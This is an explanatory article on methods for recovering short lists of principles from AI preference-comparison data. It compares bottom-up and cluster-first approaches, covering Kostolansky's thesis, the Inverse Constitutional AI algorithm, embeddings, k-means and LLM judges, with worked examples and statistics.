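# Bottom-up and clustering-based methods for deriving principles from human preference data

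## Preference data, principles and the two ways of deriving them

Preference data records which of two AI responses a person preferred. Developers use it to train and rank large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The data contains people's choices but not their reasons. Since 2024, several research groups have tried to recover the reasons by having an LLM read the data and write a short list of principles, such as "select the more polite response", that would account for most of the choices. They use one of two approaches. Bottom-up methods write principles for single comparisons and then merge similar ones. Cluster-first methods group the comparisons and then write principles for each group.

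### What a comparison records

Each item of preference data is a comparison, which consists of a prompt, two responses and a label recording which response the annotator preferred. Annotators can be paid crowdworkers, volunteers or AI models. Datasets vary a lot in size. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) lists sets of 648 comparisons (AlpacaEval), 8,011 (PRISM, which covers value-laden and controversial topics) and 55,000 (one release from the ranking site Chatbot Arena).

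The best-known way to train on such data is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fit a reward model, a network that gives any response a score. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the fit from the Bradley-Terry model, in which every item has a hidden strength $p$ and item $i$ beats item $j$ with probability

$$P(i>j)=\frac{p_i}{p_i+p_j}.$$

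Writing each strength as $p=e^{r}$, where $r$ is the score, turns this into

$$P(i>j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}},$$

so only the difference between the scores matters. A lead of one point gives a response a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. Fitting means adjusting the reward model until the observed labels become as probable as possible. The developers then train the LLM to write responses that score highly. A newer technique, direct preference optimisation (DPO), leaves out the separate reward model and fits the LLM to the labels directly.

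Model rankings use the same kind of data. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced researchers to Chatbot Arena, a site where a visitor puts one question to two anonymous models, picks the better answer and only then learns which models they were. The site gathered around 30,000 such choices in its first month. It is now called Arena, and according to Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, every major lab uses it and its paid evaluation service brings in $100 million a year.

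It is hard to infer the reason for a preference from its label. Kostolansky (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI* (a master's thesis with the same main title as the paper by Findeis and colleagues), reprints a comparison from a dataset by the AI company Anthropic in which a user wants to put ransomware on someone else's computer. The chosen response explains what ransomware is and then discusses protecting one's own files, while the rejected response recommends a way to take over the victim's machine. Harm is the obvious reason for the label, but the chosen response is also more informative and nearly three times as long. A reward model trained on many such cases may learn to favour length along with caution, because the label doesn't show which difference mattered.

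Findeis and colleagues cite studies in which people favoured assertive or grammatically correct answers over truthful ones. A model can learn this unwanted preference in training, and a leaderboard can reward it. Inspecting the reward model does not help much because it outputs a score without an explanation, and reading tens of thousands of response pairs by hand is impractical. There may also be no single reason behind a choice. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* that the considerations involved depend on context and sometimes conflict.

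### Constitutional AI and its inverse

The idea of steering a model with a short written list of principles comes from Anthropic. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant to avoid harmful answers using 16 plain-English principles, which they called a constitution, and no human labels for harm. The model first answered a provocative request, criticised its answer using a randomly drawn principle, and rewrote it, sometimes several times. The researchers fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model read a prompt, two responses and one principle, and picked a response as if in a multiple-choice test. One principle asked for the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. These picks became the labels of a new preference dataset, which was used for standard RLHF training alongside human labels for helpfulness.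 Bai and colleagues chose their principles ad hoc, and said that a larger set of stakeholders should redo them.

Constitutional AI thus goes from principles to labels. Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI) is the problem of going back: given the labels, find a constitution that would have produced them. Findeis and colleagues state it as

$$\arg\max_{c}\ \{\operatorname{agreement}(p_o,\,p_M(c))\ \text{ s.t. }\ |c|\le n\}.$$

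Here $p_o$ are the original labels, and $p_M(c)$ are the labels that a language model $M$ produces for the same comparisons when its instructions include the constitution $c$. Agreement is the percentage of comparisons on which the two sets of labels match. The solution is the constitution with the highest agreement among those with at most $n$ principles ($|c| \leq n$).

The limit on length is essential because without it, a constitution could hold one hyper-specific principle for each comparison and match every label without explaining the preferences behind them. With a limit of five or ten principles, the list has to compress the data, and Findeis and colleagues accept that it will not reproduce some labels. The share of labels that a constitution predicts correctly is called agreement or reconstruction accuracy, and it has to be compared with a baseline. Coin flips match half of the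 labels on average, and an LLM without a constitution often does much better because its training has already made its choices fairly similar to those of ordinary people. An agreement of 70% therefore means little unless we know what $M$ scores without a constitution. Ideally, researchers measure agreement on comparisons that were not used to derive the principles.

Kostolansky's MIT thesis named this problem in May 2024. Findeis and colleagues, most of them at Cambridge and LMU Munich, independently used the same term in June 2024 and describe the thesis as concurrent work. The two define success differently. Kostolansky sought a succinct set of principles underlying a dataset and tested each principle on further comparisons from the group it was derived from. Findeis and colleagues included the accuracy of the whole list of principles in their definition of the problem.

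### Judges, embeddings and k-means

The model $M$ in the formula is an LLM judge, a language model that chooses between two responses, with or without a constitution. Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human annotators more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. If a second person would reproduce only about 80% of the labels, reproducing 80% of them with a constitution is a good result.

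The best-known fault of judges is position bias, a tendency to favour whichever response comes first (or, less often, second). When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of very similar answers in a deliberately hard test, GPT-4 kept to its verdict in only 65% of cases. Their remedy was to ask twice, once in each order, and declare a tie if the verdicts differed. Position bias varies widely among newer judges. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 of them, including the leading models of April 2026, and measured how far the win rate of one position was from one half. The gap was 0.002 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.192, or a 69–31 split between positions, for Alibaba's small Qwen 3 8B.

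On MT-Bench, a standard set of questions with expert human labels, the same judges matched people on 79% to 85% of comparisons, leaving ties aside. Norman and colleagues warn that such figures flatter the judges, since some matches occur by luck. They prefer Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is now the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement that chance alone would give. A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The 21 judges scored between 0.38 and 0.51. Part of that drop probably comes from the handling of ties, because on an evenly split two-way choice 85% agreement would still give a kappa of 0.70. Even so, an LLM judge is a noisy instrument, and every reconstruction accuracy obtained with one carries some of that noise.

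Sorting texts by meaning takes a different tool. An embedding is a list of numbers, often more than a thousand of them, that a language model computes from a text in such a way that texts with similar meaning get similar lists. One can picture each text as a point in space. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two lists $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

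It equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

K-means divides such points into $k$ groups, or clusters. It starts with $k$ provisional centres and assigns each point to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its points, reassigns the points, and repeats until nothing changes. Somebody has to choose $k$ in advance, which is awkward when the purpose is to find out how many different principles there are. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) explains that too large a $k$ leaves duplicates in the list and too small a $k$ forces unrelated principles together. For principles drawn from individual comparisons, the paper's method uses hierarchical clustering, which joins similar items step by step and needs no fixed number of groups.

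Neither procedure includes any information about which kind of similarity matters. Two texts can be close together because they share a subject, a tone or an argument, and the embedding combines all of these.

### The two orders

In a bottom-up method, an LLM reads each comparison separately, together with its label, and writes one or more principles that would explain the label. The method then merges similar principles, typically by embedding them, clustering the embeddings and keeping one principle from each cluster.

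A cluster-first method embeds the comparisons themselves. Since a comparison contains several texts, the designer has to decide how to turn it into one list of numbers, for example by subtracting the embedding of the rejected response from that of the chosen one. The method clusters these lists. An LLM then reads a batch of comparisons from each cluster and writes principles that would explain the labels in the batch.

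The names cause some confusion because bottom-up methods usually cluster too. Findeis and colleagues use k-means, as does Kostolansky in some of his experiments, but their methods work in opposite orders and differ in what they cluster.

| | Bottom-up | Cluster-first |
|---|---|---|
| What the clustering step sorts | written principles | comparisons |
| What the LLM reads when it writes a principle | one comparison | several comparisons from one cluster |
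| When clustering happens | after writing | before writing |

Kostolansky calls his cluster-first approach "top-down" and proposes the bottom-up order as future work. Henneking and Beger (2025) tried both orders in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*. One version of their system clusters principles, while another clusters differences between response embeddings before generating any principles. *Beyond Preferences* clusters principles, so it counts as bottom-up despite its different clustering procedure.

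Cluster-first methods depend on the embedding to group comparisons that people decided for the same reason, before anyone has stated that reason. Bottom-up methods instead depend on the LLM to infer the reason correctly from a single comparison.

### Six comparisons

An invented dataset of three topics, with two comparisons each, illustrates the difference. In every topic, the annotator decided one comparison by brevity and the other by whether the response admitted uncertainty.

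| No. | Prompt | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | When should I prune my roses? | two sentences | a page with the same advice |
| 2 | Will my tomatoes survive tonight? | that depends on a forecast it does not have | they certainly will |
| 3 | How do I change a wiper blade? | four short steps | the same steps in a long essay |
| 4 | What is rattling under my car? | impossible to tell without an inspection | definitely the exhaust |
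| 5 | When did the Suez Canal open? | one sentence | six paragraphs with the same date |
| 6 | Why did Bronze Age cities collapse? | historians disagree | drought, and nothing else |

The two responses in each of comparisons 1, 3 and 5 are equally confident, and the two in each of comparisons 2, 4 and 6 are equally long. All twelve responses are equally polite.

Suppose we cluster first, with $k$ set to 3. Most of the words in these texts are about plants, cars or history, so the embeddings will probably reflect those topics, and k-means will pair 1 with 2, 3 with 4, and 5 with 6. Kostolansky had much the same problem with real data. An LLM asked to write one principle for the gardening pair is then given one case where the shorter response won and one where the more candid response won. It can pick one of the two reasons or write something vague enough to cover both, such as "select the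 more suitable advice".

Suppose it picks brevity, and does the same for cars and history. The constitution then amounts to one principle. A principle's vote is its verdict on a comparison, which can be "first response", "second response" or "not applicable". Its coverage is the share of comparisons to which it applies. The brevity principle has a coverage of three in six, and its vote is right all three times. The judge has no guidance on the other three comparisons, so if it guesses on those, it can expect to match 4.5 of the 6 labels overall, or 75%.

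Changing $k$ does not fix the problem. With two clusters, one contains a single topic and the other contains two, and each still has equal numbers of both reasons. With six clusters, each comparison has its own cluster, so the LLM reads single cases, as in a bottom-up method. Keeping three clusters and letting the LLM write two principles for each would help, since each cluster contains both reasons. But this produces three principles about brevity and three about uncertainty, which someone still has to merge.

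The bottom-up order starts by asking the LLM for a principle for each comparison. For comparisons 1, 3 and 5, it might write "select the response that uses fewer words", "select the more concise answer" and "prefer a short, direct reply". For comparisons 2, 4 and 6, it might write "select the response that admits what it cannot know", "avoid false certainty" and "acknowledge open questions". These principles don't mention the roses or the canal, so K-means can no longer group their embeddings by topic. With $k=2$, it should put the three brevity principles in one cluster and the three uncertainty principles in the other. Taking one principle from each cluster gives a two-principle constitution that matches all six labels. This works only if the LLM writes in general terms, because a principle like "select the shorter pruning advice" would reintroduce the topic.

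The example favours the bottom-up order because it assumes that embeddings reflect topics. If they reflected the reasons for the preferences instead, k-means would group comparisons 1, 3 and 5 together, and the LLM would get three instances of brevity together before writing anything. These would be better evidence than any single comparison.

Suppose the chosen response to the wiper question is polite as well as short, and the rejected one is rude as well as long. "Select the shorter response" and "select the more polite response" now both produce the right label for comparison 3. An LLM that reads only this comparison may well propose the politeness principle. A more capable LLM would have the same problem, because the comparison doesn't show which principle led to the choice. Kostolansky noticed this problem in his own data, and remarked that two people with different principles can easily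 choose the same response.

Comparisons 1 and 5 settle the matter. Their responses are equally polite, and the shorter one won both times. The formula of Findeis and colleagues reaches the same verdict if the constitution may hold at most two principles and the judge guesses wherever neither applies:

| Constitution | Labels it settles | Expected matches |
|---|---|---|
| brevity and uncertainty | all six | 6 of 6 |
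| politeness and uncertainty | 2, 3, 4 and 6 | 5 of 6 |
| brevity and politeness | 1, 3 and 5 | 4.5 of 6 |

This shows which principle fits the data best, but not why the annotator chose as they did in comparison 3, where politeness may have decided the choice. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own results. Their principles correlate with the labels, but nobody has shown that the annotators used them, and several constitutions may fit equally well. A seventh comparison in which the shorter response was also the ruder one would be a better test.

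The two kinds of method use similar comparisons at different stages. In a cluster-first method, similar comparisons have to be in the same cluster when the LLM writes the principle. A cluster of car questions would group comparison 3 with comparison 4, whose responses are equally long and equally polite, so comparison 4 can't show whether brevity or politeness explains the preference in comparison 3. A bottom-up method generates principles before it looks across comparisons, so the best safeguard against a wrong principle is to generate several candidates for each comparison and test them on the rest of the data, as the ICAI algorithm of Findeis and colleagues does. In such a test, brevity and politeness would each match the preference in every comparison where they applied, but brevity would apply to three comparisons and politeness to one.

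## Clustering the comparisons first in Kostolansky's thesis

In his 2024 MIT thesis, Kostolansky tried clustering the comparisons first on real data. He expected each group of related comparisons in a preference dataset to follow a few principles, perhaps only one, which an LLM could work out from a handful of examples. The comparisons in each group mostly shared a topic rather than a reason for the choice, and he concluded that the approach had failed.

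### From comparisons to principles

Kostolansky used the harmlessness half of hh-rlhf, the Anthropic dataset that contains the ransomware comparison. Findeis and colleagues describe this half as about 42,000 conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers and annotators picked the less harmful of two responses. Kostolansky embedded 5,000 of these comparisons with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large model, using two formats.

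The preamble format puts the whole comparison into one text, which the model converts into a single embedding. The text starts with a line introducing the conversation, the conversation itself, and a note that a human labeller chose one of two responses "according to a specific principle". It then gives both responses, marked as chosen and rejected, and ends with a request to describe the principle.

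The subtraction format needs two embeddings, one of the conversation followed by the chosen response and one of the conversation followed by the rejected response. Neither text contains the label. Kostolansky subtracted the second embedding from the first, hoping to get a "direction of preference". He took the idea from Word2Vec, an early system for embedding single words, in which subtracting "woman" from "man" gives a direction that represents gender. Suppose an embedding is a sum of a topic part $t$, a part $a$ for the quality that the annotator cared about, and a part $n$ for everything else in the response. Then

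$$e_{\text{chosen}}-e_{\text{rejected}}=(a_{\text{chosen}}-a_{\text{rejected}})+(n_{\text{chosen}}-n_{\text{rejected}}).$$

The topic cancels because both texts share it. If brevity decided both a gardening question and a history question, their differences should then point in the same direction. But real embeddings may not be exact sums, and the second bracket doesn't cancel. If the incidental details of the two responses are unrelated, that bracket has twice the variance it would have for one response.

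Kostolansky compared k-means with k-medoids, each with 2, 10 or 20 clusters. He added k-medoids because k-means often produced clusters of very uneven size. K-medoids uses an actual data point as the centre of each cluster instead of an average, which makes it less sensitive to outliers.

GPT-4 Turbo then read 10 labelled comparisons from each cluster and summarised the annotators' rule as an imperative. Kostolansky chose to generate three principles per cluster. To validate each principle, he used GPT-3.5 Turbo as a judge, giving it the principle and 30 comparisons from the same cluster without their labels. The judge answered A or B before explaining its reasoning. Validation accuracy is the share of its answers that matched the labels. The judge could not answer "not applicable", so it had to guess when a principle did not apply to a comparison.

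Testing a principle only inside its own cluster can give it a perfect score even when the labels are random, and more data would not fix this. Suppose 100 comparisons each pair a short response with a long one, and coin flips decide the labels. In the subtraction format, the differences point one way where the short response won and the other way where the long one won, so k-means can separate the two groups. The LLM writes "choose the shorter response" for one cluster and "choose the longer response" for the other. Both principles score 100% on further comparisons from their own clusters. A judge with both principles in its constitution would have no basis for choosing between them on a new comparison. The comparison couldn't be assigned to a cluster first, because both formats need its label to compute the embedding.

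### Scores on the harmlessness data

The table gives Kostolansky's validation accuracies in percent. The average is over the principles in a run, and the best cluster is the one with the highest score in that run.

| Method | Clusters | Preamble, average | Preamble, best cluster | Subtraction, average | Subtraction, best cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 2 | 65.0 | 66.7 | 65.0 | 73.3 |
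| k-means | 10 | 68.3 | 70.0 | 62.0 | 73.3 |
| k-means | 20 | failed | failed | failed | failed |
| k-medoids | 2 | 51.7 | 60.0 | 68.3 | 70.0 |
| k-medoids | 10 | 66.3 | 73.3 | 67.0 | 83.3 |
| k-medoids | 20 | 59.8 | 73.3 | failed | failed |

Three of the four runs with 20 clusters failed because the clusters were too uneven. The smallest ones presumably had fewer than the 40 comparisons needed to write and test a principle. In the other nine runs, average accuracy ranged from 51.7% to 68.3%.

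Kostolansky did not measure how well his judge performed without a principle. The nearest substitute is a test by Henneking and Beger, who gave a judge a list of irrelevant principles, such as preferring cats to dogs. Their judge still matched 56.6% of labels on a sample of the same harmlessness data. This is only a rough baseline, because their judging procedure and sample were different. Seven of Kostolansky's nine averages beat it by 5 to 12 points, one beats it by 3 and one falls below it. Henneking and Beger add that the two responses in a pair often differ so subtly that people struggle to guess the labels, which limits what any list of principles could achieve on this dataset.

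Kostolansky's table doesn't support the claim in his discussion that the preamble format generally works better than subtraction. In the four settings where both formats produced results, the preamble format had the higher average in one, tied in another and had the lower average in two. Its mean over the four is 62.8%, against 65.6% for subtraction, and subtraction's best cluster scored higher in all four. The preamble format did complete one run with 20 clusters where subtraction failed. Kostolansky also inspected clusters by eye, and may have found those from the preamble format more coherent.

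The figures for the setting where the preamble format won are doubtful. If ten clusters average 68.3% and the best scores 70.0%, they must all have scored almost the same. But with 30 comparisons per cluster, chance alone should spread ten scores over about 25 points. Kostolansky writes in the caption to his results that k-means was unstable with 10 clusters and that he left those values out, although the table includes them. Perhaps the average covers only some of the ten clusters.

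The size of that chance spread follows from the standard error of a proportion. For a principle with a true accuracy of 65%, tested on 30 comparisons, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.65\times0.35}{30}}\approx 0.087,$$

or about 9 percentage points. A measured score of 65% is therefore compatible with a true accuracy anywhere between about 48% and 82%.

This matters most for the 83.3%, the best score in the thesis, which means that the judge matched 25 labels out of 30. It came from a run whose ten clusters averaged 67.0%. Suppose all ten principles were equally good, with a true accuracy of 67%. Each would then have a 3.8% chance of matching at least 25 labels, and the chance that at least one of the ten would do so is

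$$1-(1-0.038)^{10}\approx 0.32.$$

So luck alone would produce a cluster this good in about one run in three. The nine completed runs had up to 68 clusters in total, and if all of those had a true accuracy of 65%, the chance of seeing at least one such score would be about 80%. Kostolansky was also cautious, but because he thought the high-scoring clusters were topic clusters like the rest, on topics where a single principle happened to fit most of the comparisons.

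### Labels with known principles

Nobody knows the true principles behind human labels, so Kostolansky also built a dataset with known principles. He took 5,000 comparisons from each half of hh-rlhf, harmlessness and helpfulness, and had an LLM relabel them. For 5,000 of the 10,000, it picked the less harmful response, the one an ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely give. For the other 5,000, it picked the more helpful response, the one a wise and helpful person would more likely give. A successful method would put comparisons labelled under different principles into different clusters.

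Kostolansky tried 2 and 20 clusters with both embedding formats. Nearly every cluster was split about evenly between the two kinds of comparison, as it would have been if the comparisons had been sorted at random.

The two formats failed in slightly different ways. In the preamble format, many clusters leaned towards one half of the original dataset, so the embeddings partly separated attempts to provoke harm from ordinary requests for help. Kostolansky took this as evidence that topic influenced the clusters more than preference did. In the subtraction format, the clusters also contained about equal shares of the two halves. Subtraction may have removed much of the topic, as he had hoped, but the clusters still didn't reflect the reasons for the labels. He attributes this to small variations in either response, which can greatly change the difference between the embeddings.

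He also found two faults in the dataset. Some comparisons were paired with a principle that didn't apply to them. If both responses to a cooking question are harmless, for example, there is no right answer about which is less harmful, and the label is close to arbitrary. In other comparisons the two principles favoured the same response, so one could not tell from the label which principle had produced it.

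The second fault puts a ceiling on any method. If the principles agree on a share $s$ of the comparisons, then even someone who knows both principles can only guess which one was used for those, and will be right half the time. The best possible score for telling the two kinds apart is

$$(1-s)+\frac{s}{2}=1-\frac{s}{2}.$$

If the two principles agreed on 70% of the comparisons, for instance, no method could sort more than 65% of them correctly. Arbitrary labels lower that limit further. Part of the even split inside the clusters may therefore come from the data, which makes it weaker evidence against clustering than it looks. Kostolansky had written two other pairs of principles, including one that paired avoiding the question with being amusing. The principles within those pairs would probably have disagreed more often, but he left them for future work.

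### Why the clusters followed topics

K-means looks for clusters whose points lie close to their centre, as measured by squared distance. The total squared distance of all points from the overall mean $\bar{x}$ is fixed, and it splits into two parts:

$$\sum_i\lVert x_i-\bar{x}\rVert^2=\sum_j\sum_{i\in C_j}\lVert x_i-\mu_j\rVert^2+\sum_j|C_j|\,\lVert\mu_j-\bar{x}\rVert^2.$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the centre of cluster $C_j$ and $|C_j|$ is the number of points in it. The first term on the right is the distance within clusters, which k-means minimises. The total is fixed, so minimising this term is the same as maximising the second, the distance between the centres and the overall mean. K-means therefore tends to split the data where it varies most.

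Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which data varies most. *Solving clustering as ill-posed problem* (2022) recounts a proof by Ding and He that these directions solve a relaxed version of the k-means problem, in which points may belong partly to a cluster. When there are two well-separated clusters, it can be enough to divide the points by whether their coordinate along the first principal component is positive or negative, a much simpler method that *An Observation on Lloyd's k-Means Algorithm in High Dimensions* (2025) describes.

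For example, suppose each comparison in a preference dataset has two coordinates. The first is 3 for car questions and −3 for gardening questions, and the second is 1 if brevity decided the label and −1 if candour did. All four combinations are equally common. If we form two clusters by topic, their centres are $(3,0)$ and $(-3,0)$, and every point has a squared distance of 1 from its centre. If we form them by reason, the centres are $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, and every point has a squared distance of 9. K-means clusters by topic because that gives smaller squared distances, even though the second coordinate clearly separates the reasons.

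Four clusters would recover all four combinations here, but real conversations have hundreds of topics, and additional clusters are more likely to split a broad topic into narrower ones. When Kostolansky increased the number of clusters, the groups were still about topics, only slightly more specific ones.

The example assumes that embeddings vary more with topic than with reason, which is a reasonable expectation for general-purpose embedding models. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, point out that developers mainly train and test such models on tasks like search, which reward placing texts on the same subject close together. They took 875 statements written by participants in surveys and online debates and had an LLM produce two versions of each, one with nearly the same words but the opposite opinion, and another with the same opinion in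 different words. An embedding model that captured opinion would place the second version closer to the original. The four models they tested did so in 48.3%, 26.7%, 8.2% and 6.3% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance.

Blair and colleagues designed these cases to be hard and did not test the OpenAI model that Kostolansky used. On naturally occurring text, the same four models correctly predicted which of two statements a participant would prefer 58% to 65% of the time. The researchers attribute most of that success to people with similar opinions using similar words.

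Yamada and Zhang (2025) report a milder result in *Out-of-the-Box Conditional Text Embeddings from Large Language Models*. They clustered Amazon reviews and scored how well the clusters matched the product category and the star rating, with 100 being a perfect match. The unsupervised version of SimCSE, an older general-purpose model, scored 16.7 for category and only 4.2 for rating. The supervised version scored 19.5 and 22.4, so topic doesn't dominate every embedding. Yamada and Zhang's method asks an LLM to express a review in one word with respect to a stated aspect, and uses the LLM's internal state just before it answers as the embedding. With Llama 3 8B, naming the aspect raised the category score from 9.4 to 30.5 and the rating score from 30.8 to 34.1.

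Kostolansky's preamble format was similar, since it ends by asking for the annotator's principle. But Yamada and Zhang used models that generate text, and on a similarity test the versions trained to follow instructions did much better than those without that training. An embedding model may treat the request as just more text to represent. The preamble and the request are also identical for every comparison, so they do little to distinguish one from another, and most of the remaining text is the conversation and its topic.

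The subtraction format needs a different explanation, because subtracting should remove at least part of the topic. Subtraction has worked in related research where the two texts differed in only one respect. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) used pairs of nearly identical texts, one true and one false, and both PCA and clustering could then find a direction in the model's internal states that tracked truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that this can fail when the texts in a pair also differ in other features, because those features survive the subtraction too and the method is biased towards whichever feature varies most.

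Two chatbot responses differ in many respects at once. The chosen response about ransomware was safer, longer and more informative than the rejected one, but it also discussed file encryption rather than remote access. The difference between their embeddings combines all of these differences, so it still partly reflects topic.

*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) offers some evidence that chosen and rejected responses differ in a consistent direction. It compares the internal states of several language models as they process each kind of response. The states mostly overlap, but there is a clear gap between their averages, which disappears when the labels are shuffled. The gap is smaller on hh-rlhf, which fits with that dataset's noisier labels. A single direction would show that annotators preferred some responses to others. Recovering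 separate principles would also require different reasons for preferring a response to produce different directions, and nothing in Kostolansky's results suggests that they did.

### The remedies he proposed

Kostolansky concluded that Inverse Constitutional AI still showed promise, but that his clustering approach had failed to extract a constitution because the clusters formed around topics. He suggested several ways to address different parts of the problem.

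The first is soft clustering. K-means and k-medoids are hard methods, which put each comparison in exactly one cluster. If the LLM's ten examples include comparisons from the wrong cluster, they can distort the principle. A soft method, such as a Gaussian mixture model, gives each comparison a degree of membership in every cluster. For example, the ransomware comparison might belong 70% to a cluster about avoiding harm and 30% to one about giving more information. Kostolansky suggested giving comparisons with higher membership more weight when writing the principle.

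This suits choices that have more than one reason, but it would not have stopped the clusters from following topics. In the example with cars and gardening, the car question decided by brevity, at $(3,1)$, and the car question decided by candour, at $(3,-1)$, are the same distance from the car centre, $(3,0)$, and the same distance from the gardening centre, $(-3,0)$. A soft method that uses these distances gives both questions the same memberships, so the LLM would again read a mixture of reasons.

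Soft assignments can be based on people's choices instead of text embeddings. *MoPLEx* (2026) fits several ranking models to data from a mixed population, assuming that different groups of people rank responses differently. Its groups reflect different patterns of preference, which is closer to what Kostolansky wanted. But they are groups of people, and the same person can choose a response for its brevity in one comparison and for its candour in the next. The method also doesn't describe the reasons for people's choices in words.

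Kostolansky's second proposal was to change the embedding by training a reward model on the comparisons and clustering the output of its final layer. Because the model is trained to predict choices, he expected this layer to represent preferences more strongly than a general-purpose embedding does. Blair and colleagues got encouraging results from a similar step. In one of their hard cases, the similarity between two statements in an ordinary embedding was 0.87 when they expressed opposite opinions and 0.82 when they expressed the same opinion. After they fitted a transformation of the embedding to participants' votes on the topic, the similarities were −0.74 and 0.99.

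Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, came closer to Kostolansky's idea. They took 550,000 comparisons, subtracted the reward model's representation of each rejected response from that of the chosen one, and applied PCA to the differences. They used each resulting direction as a separate scoring rule. With a small reward model, the best direction for humour was correct in 96.4% of test cases, against 69.0% for a model trained to give a single score. For user-friendliness, the figures were 79.8% and 50.6%. Luo and colleagues chose the best of 100 directions for each quality using the same test data, which inflates the directions' scores, but the gaps are large.

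The direction with the largest variance was also the best single predictor of choices overall, so k-means on these representations would first split the comparisons along variation related to preference. That is an improvement on splitting by topic, but it may not separate one reason from another. A split along a direction for overall quality would probably divide the comparisons with a clear winner from the close calls. The directions also come without descriptions, so someone still has to work out what each one means.

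Two further proposals would skip clustering or use it only as preparation. In prompt optimisation, an LLM writes principles, tests them on other comparisons and revises them based on the results. Kostolansky tried a version of this with a fellow MIT student. In *Iterative Interactive Inverse Constitutional AI*, Kostolansky and Manyika score a principle by how much adding it to the prompt raises a model's probability of producing the chosen response relative to the rejected one. They report that the method can overfit principles to individual prompts and responses.

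The other is sparse dictionary learning, which represents each item in a dataset as a combination of a few elements from a larger shared set. Here the elements would be candidate principles. The method would generate many of them, learn to reconstruct each choice from a small number, and keep those that perform well and overlap least. Kostolansky considered this the most uncertain of his ideas, because it may be hard to tell which principles are responsible for the results.

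His remaining proposal was the bottom-up order, and other research on grouping texts supports extracting the relevant aspect before clustering. In *Don't Reinvent the Wheel* (2025), an LLM summarises each text with respect to the aspect a user cares about, and k-means then groups the summaries. When the LLM describes a group, the prompt also includes examples from other groups, which helps it identify what sets the group apart. Kostolansky's prompt contained examples from only one cluster, so the LLM had no way to check whether a principle was specific to that cluster.

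*Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) applies the same idea to preference data and keeps topic and reason apart from the start. An LLM read 18,319 comparisons and recorded the preference and topic of each, which gave 4,469 distinct preferences and 3,012 distinct topics. The researchers grouped the two lists independently into 230 kinds of preference and 74 kinds of topic, then kept those that occurred in at least 1% of the data, which happened to leave 21 of each. Because preferences were grouped separately from topics, a car question and a gardening question could fall under the same preference. Findeis and colleagues, who also worked bottom-up, doubted that more emphasis on clustering would help.

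## Starting from single comparisons in Inverse Constitutional AI

The ICAI algorithm of Findeis and colleagues uses clustering only to remove duplicate principles, and it selects principles for the constitution by testing them on the whole dataset. The researchers released the algorithm in June 2024 and presented an extended version of the paper at ICLR 2025. They mostly used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, so their accuracies reflect what models could do in 2024. In a 2026 rerun with six models, some of them newer, Clifford and colleagues found that the constitutions predicted 64.5% of held-out labels on average.

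### The five steps

An LLM generates principles by reading one pair of responses and the annotator's choice between them, then listing the rules that most likely explain the choice. Every rule starts with "Select the response that" and has at most ten words. The LLM does this twice per comparison, once with a neutral prompt and once with a prompt in which Findeis and colleagues tell it that the annotator was looking for bad responses, to keep them away from users, and ask for rules that select bad traits. They use two prompts because GPT-3.5 Turbo struggled to write both kinds of rule from a single prompt. Rules that favour bad traits are useful because annotators sometimes prefer responses with such traits.

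If each of $N$ comparisons yields $q$ principles, testing every principle on every comparison takes $qN^2$ votes. Grouping the principles into $k$ clusters and testing one from each reduces this to $kN$. For 1,000 comparisons with six principles each, that is 6 million votes without clustering and 400,000 with 400 clusters.

In the clustering step, the algorithm embeds the principles with OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 and runs k-means on the embeddings. In the sampling step, it draws one principle at random from each cluster and drops the rest. Using a small number of clusters, $k$, saves money, but the algorithm may then drop a good principle before testing it. Findeis and colleagues found it better to use more clusters than necessary and remove the remaining duplicates after testing.

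For the test, an LLM reads each comparison without its label, together with several principles. For each principle, it votes "A", "B" or "None". Testing several principles at once uses fewer tokens, but the answer for one principle could influence the answer for the next. Findeis and colleagues expected this effect to be small when the LLM only has to compare two responses, and judged from their overall results that the votes were reliable enough. Their published code now collects repeated votes by default, which roughly triples the number of LLM calls.

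The final step is filtering. The algorithm counts each principle's correct votes $C$ and incorrect votes $I$, and discards principles that do more harm than good. It also discards any principle with a coverage below 10%, since a rule that applies so rarely is probably too specific to generalise. It ranks the rest by $C-I$ and keeps the top $n$, usually five. If a principle has coverage $c$ and is correct in a share $a$ of the comparisons it applies to, then

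$$C-I=Nca-Nc(1-a)=Nc(2a-1).$$

This score favours broad principles. A principle that applies to 90% of comparisons and is right 60% of the time scores $0.18N$, while one that applies to 20% and is right 90% of the time scores $0.16N$.

The ranking also scores each principle separately, although the goal is to make the list as a whole accurate. Two versions of the same good principle would both rank highly and take up two of the five places, even if a lower-ranked principle covered comparisons that neither of them covers. To reduce this duplication, the algorithm can optionally cluster the best-scoring principles again and keep the highest-ranked one from each cluster.

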